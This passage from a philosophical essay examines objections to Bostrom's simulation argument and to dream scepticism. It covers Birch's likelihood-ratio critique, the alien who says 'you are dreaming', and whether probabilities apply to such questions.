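Birch finds a gap in a version of this reply. In the 2003 paper, the third alternative is that almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated. That doesn't follow from my being simulated, because the simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate just me. The FAQ avoids the gap by restating the third alternative as "*we* are almost certainly simulated." But Birch thinks the argument then really has four alternatives, the original three and the bare possibility that I am simulated, and that these four put no lower limit on my credence in being simulated.

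Birch illustrates this by changing Bostrom's genetic example. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry a DNA sequence, but only non-carriers are sure to hear the true percentage. Birch denies that you must be at least 60% confident that you are a carrier. He says you have no reason to accept the figure unless you already have some reason to think you are a non-carrier, and in that case you shouldn't rely on the figure alone.

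Simple arithmetic shows when he is right. Suppose that 60 of 100 people are carriers. All 40 non-carriers hear the figure of 60%. If all the carriers hear it too, 60 of the 100 people who hear it are carriers. If only half of the carriers hear it, they make up 30 of the 70 people who do, or 43%. So your credence should depend on how often carriers hear the same figure as non-carriers.

In the same way, Bostrom's argument depends on how often simulated people live in worlds where computers seem able to run very many simulations. If there are 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and only a tenth of the simulated people live in such worlds, the odds of being simulated are still 100 to 1. A faithful ancestor simulation would give its inhabitants the same evidence about computers that the simulators' ancestors had. The objection is then another question about likelihood ratios, and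 a fairly low ratio would weaken Bostrom's argument only slightly.

The figure of 1,000 still needs to be justified. Thomas's argument and Carlsmith's repaired one seem to avoid the objection of selective scepticism, because neither requires simulated people to trust their evidence about computers. But both still require some credence that there are many simulated people.

### The alien who says you are dreaming

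Turchin and colleagues answer Medvedev with a story about an apparently omniscient alien who tells someone, "You are dreaming." On Medvedev's reasoning, a dreamer shouldn't believe anything the alien says, because information in dreams isn't trustworthy. But the person is dreaming whether or not the alien is real. If it is real, it is telling the truth, and if it isn't, the person is dreaming it.

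The example assumes a great deal. A real alien might lie, joke or know less than it seems to, and an unreal one might be a hologram, a neighbour in a costume or a waking hallucination. It is also unclear how a real alien could be right that the person is dreaming. If the person sees it standing there, they are perceiving it and must be awake. For its claim to be true, the alien would have to reach someone who was asleep, as the experimenters' spoken sums reached lucid dreamers.

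Suppose instead that a friend says "you are dreaming" over breakfast. If the friend is part of a dream, the listener is dreaming, but if the friend is real, the friend is probably teasing and the listener is awake. The conclusion no longer follows, because it depended mostly on the assumption that the alien was honest and omniscient.

The example refutes Medvedev's general claim. People can learn from a source they don't trust if the same conclusion follows whether or not the source is reliable. Bostrom's reply works the same way, but it establishes less than the alien would. If our evidence about computers is accurate, we can conclude only that one of three things is true, and two of them are compatible with our living in the original, unsimulated world.

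Bostrom says that simulators could make a window pop up in front of us with a message that we live in a computer simulation. But he is very sceptical of people who claim to have seen faults in the simulation. He thinks hallucination, misremembering and fraud are more plausible explanations of such reports, even if we are simulated. A single person who saw the window would have to consider those explanations too, and might also be dreaming. A window that everyone saw and could examine for a week would be much better evidence.

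### Do probabilities make sense here?

Sommers also doubts that it makes sense to assign probabilities to such questions. This is a different objection, because it would apply even if all our evidence were trustworthy. It is strongest if a probability has to be a frequency, since nobody can inspect a thousand universes and count how many are simulations.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Now Dreaming doubt, since people have many dreaming and waking moments and researchers can estimate what share of them are dreams. It does apply to the Always Dreaming doubt, because nobody has a sample of lives to check for lifelong dreams.

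Bostrom uses "probability" to mean credence, or degree of confidence, which doesn't require repeated trials. A juror can be fairly confident that a defendant is guilty, even though the crime happened only once. Someone who says that we are almost certainly not simulated is also expressing a credence, even without giving a number. But a juror has learned from other cases how reliable witnesses and fingerprints are, and we have no similar experience of universes. Sommers therefore seems right to distrust precise figures, but wrong if he means that no degree of confidence could be more reasonable than another.

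A neuroscientist who commented on *Grounds for a Sliver of Skepticism* had a similar worry about putting numbers on beliefs that no test could check. Schwitzgebel answered that he uses percentages as a rough measure of confidence, not as precise credences. He added that every theory of probability seems to lead to paradox if people apply it too widely.

### Whether the dream argument is safer

Someone with the Now Dreaming doubt can still have learned about dreams while awake. A person who read about REM sleep last week and dreams about it tonight may remember the facts correctly. The dream may also distort them, but the person got reliable evidence while awake and doesn't need the dream to supply it.

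People who have always been simulated have never had access to the simulators' world. Their best physics describes the simulation, and they can't wake up and compare it with anything else. People who have always been dreaming are in the same position. The dream argument is therefore safer in its Now Dreaming form, though that form supports only a small doubt about the present moment.

The evidence about dreams would also be sound inside a simulation. Simulated sleep researchers can compare their subjects' nights with their days and learn how often simulated people dream, whatever the outside world is like. Learning that we were simulated would therefore give us no particular reason to revise our estimate of how likely we are to be dreaming, though it could completely change our estimate of how many simulations the simulators' world can run.

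### What a simulated person could infer

Birch thinks a simulated person could be confident of only one thing about the limits of computers outside the simulation, which is that at least one civilisation can run at least one simulation. The computers they see don't set a minimum for the computers outside, he argues, even though a simulated computer can't do more than the computer that runs it. Simulators don't have to build a powerful simulated computer, because they only have to give one observer the experience of seeing one.

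This is a good reply if the observer only looks at the machine, but people also use computers and check the answers. If a computer finds the factors of a large number and someone checks the result by multiplying them, then something probably did the calculation, unless the simulators chose the number themselves or interfered with the check. A simulated person could therefore infer that the outside world has at least as much computing power as they have tested. That would be far less than Bostrom needs, because his estimates concern planet-sized computers, which nobody has built.

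Birch allows one exception, based on Elga's work. Suppose I know that the world contains both an unsimulated person and a simulated one with exactly my experiences, and that the unsimulated person's beliefs about physics are accurate. I can then be unsure which one I am without doubting the physics, because both have the same true beliefs about it. If the simulated person saw bananas as a different colour, I would have to doubt what colour bananas are, but not how fast computers can run.

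Simulated people could therefore differ from unsimulated people in many ways and still have sound evidence about computing, as long as the simulators represented computing accurately. Birch sees no reason to assume they would. Simulators running an ancestor simulation would have a reason to, since they want to reproduce their own past and false physics could make the reproduction inaccurate. But the inhabitants could rely on this only if they knew they were in that kind of simulation.

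Even finding other simulations wouldn't tell simulated people much about their own world. Thomas notes Crawford's point that if we discovered a great many simulations running in our world, we would hardly be likely to live in one of *those*. To learn about the computer running their own world, simulated people would need the simulators to tell them about it, and some reason to believe them.
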